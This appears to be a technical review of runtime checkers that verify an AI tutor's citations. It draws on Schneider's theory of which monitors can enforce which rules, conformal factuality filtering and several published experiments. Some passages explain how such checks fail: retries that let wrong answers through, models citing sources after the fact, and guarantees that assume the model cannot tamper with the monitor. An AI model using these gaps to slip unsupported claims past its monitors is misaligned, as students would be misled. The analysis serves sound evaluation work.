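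Under Solatorio's rounding policy, the program rounds both the displayed number and the record's value, then compares the results. If the record contains 5.7 and the policy allows rounding to whole numbers, a displayed 6.4% passes because both values round to 6. A developer should instead round only the record's value and require the displayed number to equal the result.

Another theorem, completeness under honest tokens, covers the opposite error, which is rejecting a correct number. If the model tags a number with a record, and the number matches that record under the policy, the verifier always marks it as verified. A correct number without a tag stays unverified. The equivalent guarantee for a citation checker is that a draft with a valid citation for every claim always passes. If the checker refuses a correct draft, then a citation is missing or wrong, or a rule is too strict.

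The third property is fail-closed behaviour. A number never gets the verified mark if it has no tag, an unknown identifier or a value that does not match. The term is looser here than for a tutor that withholds answers, because the unverified number stays on the screen and the reader has to notice the warning or the missing mark.

The last theorem concerns changes of policy. If policy $\Pi_1$ is stricter than policy $\Pi_2$, then

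$$\{t : \text{verified under } \Pi_1\} \subseteq \{t : \text{verified under } \Pi_2\}.$$

A stricter policy can only remove verified marks, so a developer can tighten a rule without adding false positives, although doing so reduces coverage.

The theorem assumes that the text stays the same, but a tutor that asks for a new draft after a failed check changes the text. A strict checker could reject a correct first draft for breaking a formatting rule, then accept a wrong second draft that follows the rule and show it to the student. A looser checker would have shown the student the first draft.

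Numbers are easier to match than prose because a program can convert them to the same units and format, then compare the values. Sentences have no standard form to convert to. "Present value falls as the rate rises" and "a lower rate makes future payments worth more today" mean nearly the same but share few words, while "a higher rate raises present value" and "a higher rate lowers present value" differ by one word but contradict each other. Equations are in between. A program can substitute random values into $C/(1+r)^n$ and $C(1+r)^{-n}$ and find that the results agree, which is good evidence that they are equivalent.

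### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Solatorio's theorems describe one protocol. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asks more generally which rules a program can enforce if it can only watch another program step by step and stop it before a violation. Firewalls and operating systems work this way, and so does a citation checker, which treats each of the tutor's messages as a step.

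Schneider shows that such a monitor can only enforce what computer scientists call safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. For a rule to qualify, three things have to be true. The monitor must be able to judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs. A violation must be final, so that nothing the program does later can make up for it. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. If $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ means that the run $\sigma$ is acceptable, and $\tau\sigma$ is the run that starts with the finite sequence $\tau$ and continues with $\sigma$, the last two requirements are

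$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma:\ \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i]),$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$.

"No answer with an unknown identifier reaches the student" is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment and no later message can undo it.

"Every question eventually gets a supported answer" is not a safety property, because however long the student has waited, the answer might still come. In Schneider's example of a shop, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than delivering the goods after a customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. Likewise, a checker can block a model's bad answers but cannot make it produce a good one.

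A deterministic check can't prove grounding either, but for a different reason. An answer is grounded in a source if it depends on that source, so that a different source would have led to a different answer. Establishing this requires comparing runs, as do the information-flow policies that Schneider shows this method can't enforce. Suppose one model reads the present-value formula and explains it, while another answers from memory and attaches the right identifier afterwards. If they produce the same text, a checker can't tell them apart. The difference doesn't affect a student who receives that text, but the second model is likely to get the answer wrong if the course uses an unusual definition.

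The rule that teachers care about most, that no unsupported claim reaches a student, has the form of a safety property. Schneider's result shows that only safety properties are enforceable, but a safety property may still be unenforceable for other reasons. The monitor must be able to compute whether each step is allowed, and nobody has a program that can determine, with the certainty of a lookup, whether a passage supports a claim. Developers therefore enforce a rule that they can compute and hope that it approximates the one they want.

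Instead of stopping a program that violates a rule, a monitor could notify it of the violation and let it try something else. Schneider finds that this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Asking the model for a new draft may get more answers to students, but it does not strengthen the guarantee.

Some later monitors can do more than stop a program. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes a hierarchy in which some monitors suppress steps, some insert them, and the most powerful do both. These can enforce certain rules that require something to happen. A tutor's fixed refusal message is such an insertion, and it can ensure that every question gets a reply within ten seconds. Deleting failed claims is a suppression. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) reports an objection that the standard requirements for such monitors do not specify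 how much a monitor may change a run that breaks the rule. This matters for a tutor because deleting one sentence and deleting the whole answer may both satisfy the citation rule.

Schneider's result and the proof at the start of this section both assume that the monitor can observe every relevant step and stop the program, and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Whether a real tutor meets these conditions is a question of security.

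### The error rate among delivered answers

A teacher can't work out from a guarantee about identifiers how many of the answers students see are wrong. That depends on three quantities: the share $e$ of drafts that are wrong or unsupported, the share $b$ of those drafts that the checker passes, and the share $a$ of correct drafts that it refuses.

Of all drafts, a share $eb$ is wrong and passes, and a share $(1-e)(1-a)$ is right and passes. Together they make up the delivered answers, so the error rate among delivered answers is

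$$\frac{eb}{eb + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

*Mining or Synthesis?*, a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, derives the same formula for a verifier that never refuses a right answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the complement, the share of accepted answers that are right. The values in this table are illustrative and do not come from measurements:

| Wrong drafts ($e$) | Wrong drafts passed ($b$) | Right drafts refused ($a$) | Errors among delivered answers | Drafts withheld |
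|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 5% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 4.3% | 53% |
| 10% | 100% | 5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

In the first row, the model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong. The checker passes 80 of the wrong drafts and 855 of the 900 right ones, so 80 of the 935 delivered answers (8.6%) are wrong, only slightly below the 10% error rate without a checker. A checker that only looks up identifiers could do this poorly if most wrong drafts cite real nodes. If the checker catches four in five wrong drafts, as in the second row, the error rate falls to 2.3%.

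The third row has the same checker but a worse model, and its error rate is almost as high as the first row's, so the choice of model still matters with a good checker.

The fourth row shows the limits of Solatorio's theorem about stricter policies. Compared with the second row, the checker refuses half of the right drafts and catches no more wrong ones. Students see the same number of wrong answers, as the theorem allows, but the share of answers that are wrong nearly doubles.

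In the last row, the checker makes things worse than having none. It refuses some right drafts and passes every wrong one. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds of an error after the check} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{b}{1-a}.$$

The checker helps only if wrong drafts pass less often than right ones, that is, if $b < 1-a$. This condition can fail because a confidently wrong model may format its citations perfectly, while a careful draft may be rejected for a sensible remark that no node covers.

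The formula underestimates the error rate when retries are allowed. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly every time, and the other 10% wrongly every time because the graph lacks the relevant material. With $b = 20\%$, $a = 5\%$, and independent checker verdicts on each draft, the error rate is 2.3% after one draft and 3.9% if a second is allowed. With unlimited retries it returns to 10%, because a wrong answer to each of the remaining questions eventually passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks, where unit tests served as the checker. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remained, a solution that passed was more likely to be wrong.

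### Stronger checks and what they cost

To lower $b$, a developer has to test more than identifiers. The most rigid option is verbatim insertion, in which the model chooses nodes but writes no course content, and a program pastes the text of those nodes into the answer. If the whole answer is pasted text, the graph contains every sentence in it, so the support condition holds automatically.

A tutor that only pastes text from the graph cannot rephrase a definition for a student who didn't understand it, or respond to a particular mistake in a student's working. The nodes also have to be complete statements, and only eight of the 37 entries in Syed's printed graph are. The model can still choose the wrong node or leave out an important one, and a sentence that begins "this bound also holds" may mean something else in a new place. A compromise would be to paste definitions and formulas and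 let the model write the connecting text, which would then need its own check.

Solatorio's protocol matches values, which lets the model write freely around the numbers. This method suits a course on national accounts better than one on the history of economic thought. The protocol does not yet cover calculated results such as ratios, which Solatorio suggests verifying by repeating the calculation from the underlying records.

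A semantic check tests whether the node supports the claim. Developers commonly use an entailment classifier, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another, but they can also use a large language model to score the support. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier given the whole reference text did as well as or better than the language models. They report that it used over a hundred times less computation, but their figures for one pass over the same amount of text imply about thirty times less than gpt-oss-20b, one of the language models they tested. Using a larger scoring model did not reliably improve the results.

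A semantic check still gives a formal guarantee, but only that the classifier judged every claim in each delivered answer to be supported. This guarantee is only as useful as the classifier. Running the check several times and taking a majority vote may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* constructs an example in which 60% of wrong answers are convincing enough to pass any single check three times out of four, and the rest pass one time in twenty. A single check passes 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many checks passes 60%, because the convincing ones now pass almost every time. If 40% of drafts are right and 90% of those pass, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%.

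### Conformal factuality: a statistical guarantee

A semantic score can be wrong about any given claim, but statistics can bound how often these errors reach the reader. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into claims, score each claim by how likely it is to be true, and delete those below a threshold. They set the threshold using a calibration set of answers whose claims people have marked as true or false.

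For each answer in the calibration set, the program finds the lowest threshold that is safe, meaning that at this threshold or any higher one, every surviving claim is true. It then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest. With $n$ calibration answers and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, it picks the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and uses it for all new answers. The theorem is that

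$$P(\text{no false claim remains in a new answer}) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

The proof is a counting argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its safe threshold is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. With 50 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the program picks the 41st threshold. The probability that the new answer's threshold is no higher than that is 41/51, or 80.4%. The argument works for any scoring method, even a random one, but a poor method makes the program delete more claims.

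For a tutor's answers, people could mark whether the cited node supports each claim, instead of whether the claim is true. The theorem holds for any definition of correctness that the markers can apply, so it would then bound how often an answer contains an unsupported claim. Identifier lookups do not check whether claims are supported.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers. Most of the short biographies contained at least one false claim, and deleting around half of the claims raised the share of fully correct biographies to about 80%. For mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

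In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's mathematics examples, GPT-4 had to add $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. It evaluated the middle term as $i$ instead of $-i$ and got $3i$, when the correct sum is $i$. The filter removed the false claims, so a student would see correct steps for the first and last terms but no answer. The method assesses each claim separately and can delete claims but not repair them. Another program then merges the remaining claims into a text, and the guarantee assumes that this program adds and removes nothing. Mohri and Hashimoto also used GPT-4 for this step, so the guarantee depends on a language model meeting that condition.

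The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. A tutor with a 90% guarantee could be right 97.5% of the time on the four-fifths of questions that are easy and 60% of the time on the rest. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this imbalance in biographies, where the filtered answers were less reliable for people who probably appeared rarely in the training data. They calibrate the probabilities for groups of questions, such as medical topics. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also proves a separate guarantee for each group. A course could use its chapters as groups, but each chapter would need enough marked answers of its own.

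High guarantees can also leave very little text. When Cherian and colleagues asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer. Their method can lower the guarantee for each question to keep most of the answer, and here it kept nearly everything at 63%. A student probably wouldn't know what to do with an explanation that is 63% certain to be free of errors. Cherian and colleagues also improved the scoring, which raised the average share of claims kept at the 90% level from 24% to 39%.

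Chen and colleagues tested the approach on systems that give the model a reference text, which is closer to how a tutor works. When the factuality target was high, many answers were left empty, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered the output of other models, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones lowered factuality sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored factuality to the target but left more answers empty.

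A course tutor would have the same problem whenever the model or the graph changes, or when students ask harder questions in the weeks before the exam. After each change, someone has to mark a new set of answers before the guarantee applies again. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) instead spreads the marking over time. Its method sometimes queries an oracle, a source of correct verdicts, while the system is running and adjusts its thresholds accordingly. The paper proves bounds on both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections that hold with high probability. In a school, the oracle would probably be the teacher, who would have to keep marking some of the tutor's answers for as long as students use it.

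## Experiments on what checkers block and let through

To measure a citation checker, a researcher would collect a tutor's drafts, ask people to mark each one right or wrong, and count how many right and wrong drafts the checker withholds. The experiments closest to the tutoring proposal each do only part of this. Some don't compare results with and without the checker, and some don't mark the withheld drafts. The TEAS experiment, the closest to a tutor with a knowledge graph, has no checker.

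### The TEAS comparison

Syed put five questions about the optimization text to four models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, received the text and the graph. Two larger models, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, received only the text. It is unclear whether the fourth model, R1 Distill, received the text. Syed describes it as one of the models that did, but the results table lists its grounding as "None".

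Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the 20 answers on five criteria, with up to three points for each. The averages were:

| Model | Accuracy | No invented content | Guiding questions | Citations | Format | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with graph | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 11.6 |
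| R1 Distill 14B | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

(The criteria in the last two rows add up to 0.2 less than the reported totals.)

The citation column mostly reflects how Syed wrote the scoring rules. An answer needed node identifiers to earn three points, and only the 8B model had any to cite. The two larger models averaged 2.0, the highest score they could get. Without this criterion, the 8B model's lead over the 80B model shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.4, a total of two points out of the 60 available across five questions. Most of its remaining lead over the 120B model comes from teaching style, because the 120B model kept answering its own questions.

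Syed hid the models' names from the judge and shuffled the answers, but the node identifiers still showed which answer came from the model with the graph. The one evaluation that Syed prints praises that answer for its "Excellent citations with node IDs". The printed parts of the judge's prompt include a reference answer but not the graph. Full marks for citations therefore show that the answers contained identifiers, but someone would still have to check those identifiers against the graph.

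The 8B model lost one point for invented content on one of its five answers. That is a good result, but Syed claimed that inventing content was impossible. The 120B model got the same score without a graph and was slightly more accurate. The 80B model lost points on this measure partly because it made up illustrations, such as a logistic regression with five features.

The experiment also can't separate the graph's effect from the model's, because Syed did not run Qwen3-8B without the graph. Each model answered each question once, at a sampling setting that leaves its output partly random, so a second run might reverse a gap of two points.

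### CiteGuard-RAG's rule and its housing-law test

Barua and colleagues built a checker and measured its performance. It requires each sentence to cite one of the retrieved passages and to resemble that passage in at least one of two ways.

The first measure is word overlap. If $T_s$ is the set of words in the sentence and $T_e$ the set of words in the cited evidence, then

$$\text{overlap}(s,e) = \frac{|T_s \cap T_e|}{|T_s|},$$

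and 0.10 is enough to pass. A sentence of ten different words needs to share only one with the passage. The second measure compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a small model computes so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Here a similarity of 0.40 is enough, where identical texts score 1.

These checks test whether a sentence is on the same topic as its source, so the rule can catch a sentence about something else but not one that reverses its source. Suppose the source states that a higher discount rate lowers the present value, and the tutor writes that "a higher discount rate raises the present value". Seven of the tutor's eight words appear in the source, so the overlap is 0.875, almost nine times the threshold. The embeddings would very likely be similar too. Barua and colleagues chose the thresholds in pilot runs to avoid rejecting valid paraphrases, and they acknowledge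 that the checks may miss complex reasoning.

Their main test used 150 questions about 18 housing-law documents, of which 123 had an answer in the documents. They report these results with the validation layer on and off:

| | Validation on | Validation off |
|---|---|---|
| Search found the right evidence | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Correct, grounded answers | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Valid citations | 98.3% | 12.3% |
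| Hallucinated answers | 0.0% | 18.6% |

With validation on, the program in the same test asked for a new draft on only 0.9% of questions. That makes it hard to believe that the checker turned a nearly useless system into a nearly perfect one, as the figures above suggest.

In the published algorithm, every draft that fails the check triggers a new draft, so the check can have changed the outcome for only about 0.9% of questions. Even with all the false refusals (1.8% of answerable questions) added, the total is under 3%. Removing a check that affects one or two questions out of 150 should lower accuracy by a point or two, but the reported drop is 89.6 points, or about 134 questions.

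So something else must have changed when Barua and colleagues switched validation off, but they do not describe what the setting removed. It may also have removed the instruction to cite sources, in which case most answers would have had no citation and failed the scoring whatever their content. The hallucination figure fits this explanation. If both percentages refer to the same questions, about 73% of the answers without validation were neither grounded nor hallucinated. Or the scoring may have counted an answer as grounded only if the validation layer had approved it. Either way, the comparison does not show that the checker caused the improvement.

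The team also ran the test with two models, Mistral and Qwen, and got results identical to the decimal on all four measures compared. They conclude that the search, prompt and validation constrain the models so strongly that the choice of model hardly matters. But if the validation layer almost never intervened, the similarity must come from the search and the prompt, or from questions that were easy for both models.

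The hallucination rate of 0.0% is also less impressive than it looks. Barua and colleagues define it as finding no unsupported claims under the implemented checks. An answer must pass those checks to reach the reader, so measuring it with the same checks will find nothing wrong. They similarly caution that the figure does not rule out legal or factual errors.

Some of the percentages do not fit the stated number of questions. The documents lacked an answer to 27 questions, and the system reportedly refused 96.4% of them, but 26 out of 27 is 96.3%. The figures for the alternative search settings are all multiples of 1/65, while those for the winning configuration are not. For example, 90.8% is 59/65, and no whole number out of 150 or 123 gives that percentage. The team may have compared the configurations on different sets of questions, which would make the winner's lead hard to interpret.

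### CiteGuard-RAG on privacy policies and contracts

The same system did much worse on PrivacyQA and CUAD, two public datasets that its developers had not written. PrivacyQA contains users' questions about privacy policies, and experts marked the relevant passages. In CUAD, the task is to find particular clauses in contracts.

| | PrivacyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 50 |
| Valid citations | 100% | 100% |
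| Accuracy | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Answerable questions refused | 18.7% | 56.0% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Questions that triggered a new draft | 30.0% | 28.0% |

Citation validity was perfect on both datasets, so a checker that only looked up citations would have approved every wrong answer the system delivered. The perfect score is unsurprising because the model only had to cite one of up to four numbered passages.

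The accuracy figures count correct refusals, so they overstate how well the system answered questions. On CUAD, the percentages are consistent with 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable questions. The system correctly refused 23 of the unanswerable ones, but it also refused 14 of the answerable ones and tried to answer the other 11. Its 54% accuracy means 27 correct outcomes, of which 23 were refusals and only four were answers. Refusing every question would have scored 50%.

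On PrivacyQA, the percentages are consistent with 166 answerable and 34 unanswerable questions. The same calculation gives 143 delivered answers, of which 32 were wrong.

Some of those answers may have been acceptable. PrivacyQA's experts marked long passages instead of writing short model answers, and Barua and colleagues report that a concise, supported answer could fail to match them. CUAD expects exact clauses rather than explanations. Barua and colleagues treat it as a stress test, and a tutor would probably do better on ordinary course questions.

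Most refusals on CUAD came from stages before the checker. The system refused 37 questions but asked for a new draft on only 14, so loosening the checker would not have prevented at least 23 of the refusals. In those cases, either the search step rated the evidence insufficient or the model followed its instruction to refuse when unsure.

PrivacyQA gives better evidence about retries. The program rejected drafts on 60 questions, asked for new ones, and accepted 59 of the replacements. Barua and colleagues don't report how many of the 59 were right, so we can't tell whether the feedback mostly improved the answers or mostly helped the model phrase and cite bad ones so that they passed.

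Three of the 50 final CUAD responses contained claims that the cited evidence did not support, although the algorithm is supposed to reject any draft with an unsupported sentence. The evaluation may have used a stricter test than the checker. Or the program may have followed the looser rule in the team's description and accepted a second draft that had improved but still contained unsupported sentences.

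### Exact quotations and an entailment classifier at Lethbridge

CiteGuard-RAG's thresholds are loose, so its misses do not show how a stricter check would perform. Shapiro and Lindemann tried a stricter check that required exact quotations, using business-course material and conversations like those of real students.

They froze twelve test cases, each with a question, the earlier conversation and a fixed set of source passages. Because the passages were fixed, the search step could not cause a bad answer. Several cases were hard in ways typical of tutoring. In some, the tutor had already given a wrong answer and had to correct it. In others, the student referred back to an earlier example or asked for a fact the sources lacked.

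The model had to list its sources with verbatim quotations before writing its answer. A program then checked that each source belonged to the case, that the quotation appeared in it, and that the source numbers in the answer were correct. All twelve drafts were in a readable format, and nine passed these checks. One of the nine was materially wrong because it presented a benefit of holding cash as guaranteed, when the source said the benefit depended on certain conditions. The quotation check could not catch this error because it compared the quotation only with the source, not with the answer.

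The program withheld the other three drafts. Two cases lacked the necessary evidence, so withholding was right, but the third was a follow-up question that the tutor could have answered.

One wrong answer out of nine is 11%, but nine answers are too few for a useful estimate. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from 2% to 44%. That interval also assumes the cases are a random sample of what students ask, but the developers chose them to cover known difficulties. The trial shows that an exact-quotation check can let a serious error through, but not how often this would happen in a course.

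Shapiro and Lindemann also compared the new configuration with the tutor that students were using, which ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The new one was substantially better in three cases, modestly better in two and worse in three. One result was mixed, and the rest were ties. The new configuration corrected accounting and pricing mistakes that the old tutor repeated. But the developers had changed the model, the prompt, the answer format and the validation all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. The new model had about 35 billion parameters, which may explain much of the gain. The comparison didn't include the new model without validation, so nobody can count the wrong answers that the check prevented.

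A separate experiment at Lethbridge tested an entailment classifier on two errors that the production tutor had made. With the contradiction threshold the developers had proposed, the classifier missed both. It did detect simplified versions of some errors, so the difficulty seems to lie partly in how real answers are written. An error in a tutor's explanation is often in a long sentence that also contains several correct statements.

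A stricter setting that rejected every sentence the source does not positively imply would have caught more. But it would also have deleted a harmless hypothetical teaching example, which the classifier labelled neutral, meaning neither implied nor contradicted. Shapiro and Lindemann conclude that they have not demonstrated a working factual guard. Their account is more a warning from practitioners than a measurement, because they describe the experiment in one paragraph and do not name the classifier, the threshold or the number of cases.

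### What VERITYGATE's four gates rejected

The Lethbridge trial is small, and its developers did not count errors by type. Gupta's benchmark for VERITYGATE, which checks explanations of credit-card recommendations, counts errors by type on a much larger scale. It combines 50 spending profiles with three reward goals and three language models. Gupta tested each of these 450 combinations with the full evidence graph in the prompt and with only a short summary. He ran all 900 cases both without a retry and with one.

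The table shows the results for the prompts with the graph, after one retry. The number of claims checked is an approximation calculated from Gupta's other figures. A claim can fail more than one gate.

| Model | Claims checked | Unknown identifier | Name not allowed | Number not allowed | Wrong type of evidence | Share of claims passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 930 | 4 | 43 | 97 | 652 | 28.0% |
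| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,300 | 0 | 3 | 84 | 753 | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,840 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 841 | 54.3% |

The first gate is the identifier lookup that Syed proposed for tutors. It rejected four of roughly 4,100 claims, while all four gates together rejected more than half. Even before the retry, the lookup found only six errors for GPT-4o-mini and one for Sonnet. Gupta's prompt lists every identifier the model may cite, and with that list these models hardly ever invented one.

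The fourth gate, which checks whether the type of evidence matches the claim, accounted for nearly all the rejections. In a smaller run that recorded the citations in detail, 138 of 139 claims that failed this gate cited evidence of the wrong type. Models often supported a claim about a fee with the node for the best card in a spending category, instead of the node for calculating when the fee pays off.

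A rejected claim may still be true, because a model can state correctly that a card is worth its fee but attach the wrong node. Gupta calls the figures rejection rates rather than hallucination rates. The prompt showed the type of every node but did not explain which type each claim needed, so the models had to guess the rule on the first draft. The retry prompt stated the rules that a draft had broken. This helped GPT-4o-mini most, raising its share of passing claims by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for Sonnet and no clear change for Llama.

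Two small studies with human raters give some idea of how closely the gates' decisions match a careful reader's. In the study of the fourth gate, three raters judged 25 rejected claims without seeing the program's verdict. A majority of the raters agreed that the cited evidence was unsuitable in 22 cases. One rater was consistently more lenient and accepted a summary of the final amounts as evidence for comparisons, which is also a reasonable view and one a teacher might well take.

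The other study covered the first three gates and had much worse results. The raters judged whether each of 25 claims used only names and numbers that appeared in the evidence. Their majority verdict matched the program's on 12 of 24 usable items, about what chance would produce. In four cases, all three raters accepted a claim that the program had rejected, mostly because it treated two ways of writing the same number as different numbers. The program's verdicts are consistent, but in this sample they often differed from a reader's.

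Another weakness is that claims can pass even when the prompt omits the graph. Models given these prompts saw no evidence nodes and so had no identifiers to cite, yet 41.6% of Sonnet's claims passed all four gates after a retry. Such a claim could pass only by citing nothing, which the program allows for some types of claim, or by guessing an identifier, which is easy when identifiers look like "ev_5". Before the retry, GPT-4o-mini's claims passed more often without the graph (26.1%) than with it (19.7%), because its explanations without the graph were shorter and mentioned fewer things that the program could test.

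Answers can therefore pass at a high rate and still tell the reader very little, so Gupta also counts the claims that reach the reader. With the graph and one retry, GPT-4o-mini delivered 1.7 claims per explanation and Sonnet delivered 6.7. About a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations lost every claim, compared with 1.3% of Sonnet's. The retry reduced the number of delivered claims for Llama and Sonnet because the models dropped claims instead of repairing them.

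Filtering may also make the text less pleasant to read. Gupta asked GPT-4o to choose the more useful of two explanations, one filtered and one written without the graph. GPT-4o tended to choose the unfiltered one for all three models. But it picked whichever came first in 83% of calls and was given no evidence to check either text against, so the result is only weak evidence of what readers prefer and doesn't measure accuracy.

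The benchmark has no condition in which readers receive the claims unfiltered, and nobody marked the claims true or false on a large scale. Gupta acknowledges that the benchmark covers only one subject and does not test adversarial outputs. The result that best transfers to a tutor is probably that models given a list of valid identifiers cite from the list but often choose the wrong entry.

### Claims that depend on two sources

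All of these checks depend on one source being enough to settle a claim, but many claims in a course need two. For example, a student might ask why a bond's price falls when interest rates rise. One node gives the price as the present value of the bond's payments, and another gives the present-value formula. The answer follows only from both nodes together.

In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) measured what happens when a program judges sources for such questions one at a time. The program filters passages before the model writes its answer and does not check the finished answer, but the experiments are still relevant because it uses an entailment classifier, as many semantic checks do.

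In one of Kumar's examples, the question is what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The passage about the film names the actress, Shirley Temple. The passage about Temple gives the position, but the question never mentions her. A program that compares each passage with the question is likely to discard the one that contains the answer.

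Kumar measures how well the classifier separates needed passages from irrelevant ones by the probability that it scores a needed passage higher than an irrelevant one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 0.927 on SQuAD, a set of questions that a single passage can answer. On three sets of multi-step questions, it reached 0.643, 0.523 and 0.560. Inserting the correct answer into the statement to be tested helped only a little, so poor wording was not the problem.

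Removing the passages that failed the test then made the answers worse. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference changed as follows:

| Question set | All five passages | After filtering one by one |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.0% | 33.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.0% | 27.8% |
| MuSiQue (two-step questions) | 20.9% | 9.7% |

The filter kept 1.2 passages per question on average and removed more than half of the needed passages. On HotpotQA, filtering did more damage with a larger model, because that model could have used the removed evidence. With the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), no method was distinguishable from any other. Kumar claims in the abstract that filtering was significantly worse in every combination tested, but the results for the smallest model do not support this.

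The classifier did much better when it saw both needed passages together. On 200 HotpotQA questions, it gave these pairs an average probability of 0.540 of implying the answer, compared with 0.127 for pairs of one needed passage and one irrelevant passage.

A citation checker should test a claim against all its cited nodes together. If it compares the bond claim with each node separately and requires every comparison to succeed, it will reject a correct explanation. But when nodes are combined, a model might get a claim accepted more easily by citing ten of them, so a developer would also want to limit how many a claim may cite.

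Kumar's second remedy is to break the question into steps. When the statement came from the original question, the classifier identified the passage needed for a later step barely better than chance, at 0.546. With sub-questions supplied by the dataset's creators, it reached 0.840. With sub-questions written by a general-purpose language model that had seen the top search result, it reached 0.637. Kumar did not test whether breaking questions into steps leads to better answers. A tutor could ask the model to make each step of a derivation a separate claim with its own citation, which would give the classifier an easier task. However, Kumar's figures are for questions and may not carry over to claims in an explanation.

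### The trade between misses and false refusals

Only two of these systems have enough published data to compare the wrong answers they delivered with the good questions they refused. The counts for CiteGuard-RAG are reconstructed from percentages.

| Test | Answers delivered | Wrong among them | Questions refused | Answerable among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barua and colleagues, PrivacyQA | 143 | 32 (22%) | 57 | 31 |
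| Barua and colleagues, CUAD | 13 | 9 (69%) | 37 | 14 |
| Shapiro and Lindemann, frozen cases | 9 | 1 (11%) | 3 | 1 |

The system refused about three quarters of the CUAD questions, yet most of the answers it gave were wrong. A stricter check on the same drafts would let through fewer wrong answers but refuse more correct ones. When the subject changes, both kinds of error can increase together, so a school can't assume that a tutor that often refuses is reliable when it answers.

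None of these tests measures the share of wrong drafts that the checker passes, which matters most in the formula for errors among delivered answers. Measuring it requires grading the withheld drafts as well as the delivered ones. If only the delivered answers are graded, one wrong answer among nine could mean that the checker stopped most of the errors or that the model made only one.

The experiments agree that identifier lookups catch little. Gupta's lookup rejected about one claim in a thousand. On PrivacyQA and CUAD, every citation was valid, but 41 delivered answers were wrong. The serious error at Lethbridge came with a real quotation from a real source. In all three cases, the system gave the model the permitted sources, which makes it unlikely to invent any. A lookup would catch more if the model cited from memory, but a tutor built on a knowledge graph doesn't need to allow that.

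Tests of names, numbers, wording or meaning can reject more, but here they also rejected correct numbers in an unexpected format and would have removed harmless examples. A school could find out whether such a test is worth adding by saving a few hundred of its tutor's first drafts, asking teachers to mark them all without seeing the checker's verdicts, and running each candidate test on the same drafts. The marking would take teachers some days, but the school could reuse the marked drafts to compare thresholds.

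## Audits of how often a real citation fails to support its claim

In the experiments above, models given a list of permitted sources rarely cited one that did not exist, so a school mainly needs to know how often a citation to a real source fails to support its claim. Researchers have counted such citations in systems that answer legal, medical and general questions.

A citation can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a finance tutor tells a student that a payment due in ten years is worth less today if the discount rate rises. If the tutor cites a node that isn't in the graph, the source is missing. If it cites the node that defines the discount rate, the source exists but doesn't support the claim. If it cites the present-value formula, the source supports the claim but may have gone unused, since the model could have written the sentence from memory and picked the node afterwards.

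An identifier lookup detects only missing sources, and even those are easy to find only because nodes have codes. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected scholarly references with invented or altered titles, authors and publication details. GPTZero, a commercial detection tool, flagged 1,809 of 2,500 fakes that the team had generated and 338 of 467 from real manuscripts, or 72% in both cases. A course graph has an advantage over a reading list because a checker can look up a code instead of matching these details.

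### Citing a graph: KaLMA and CAQA

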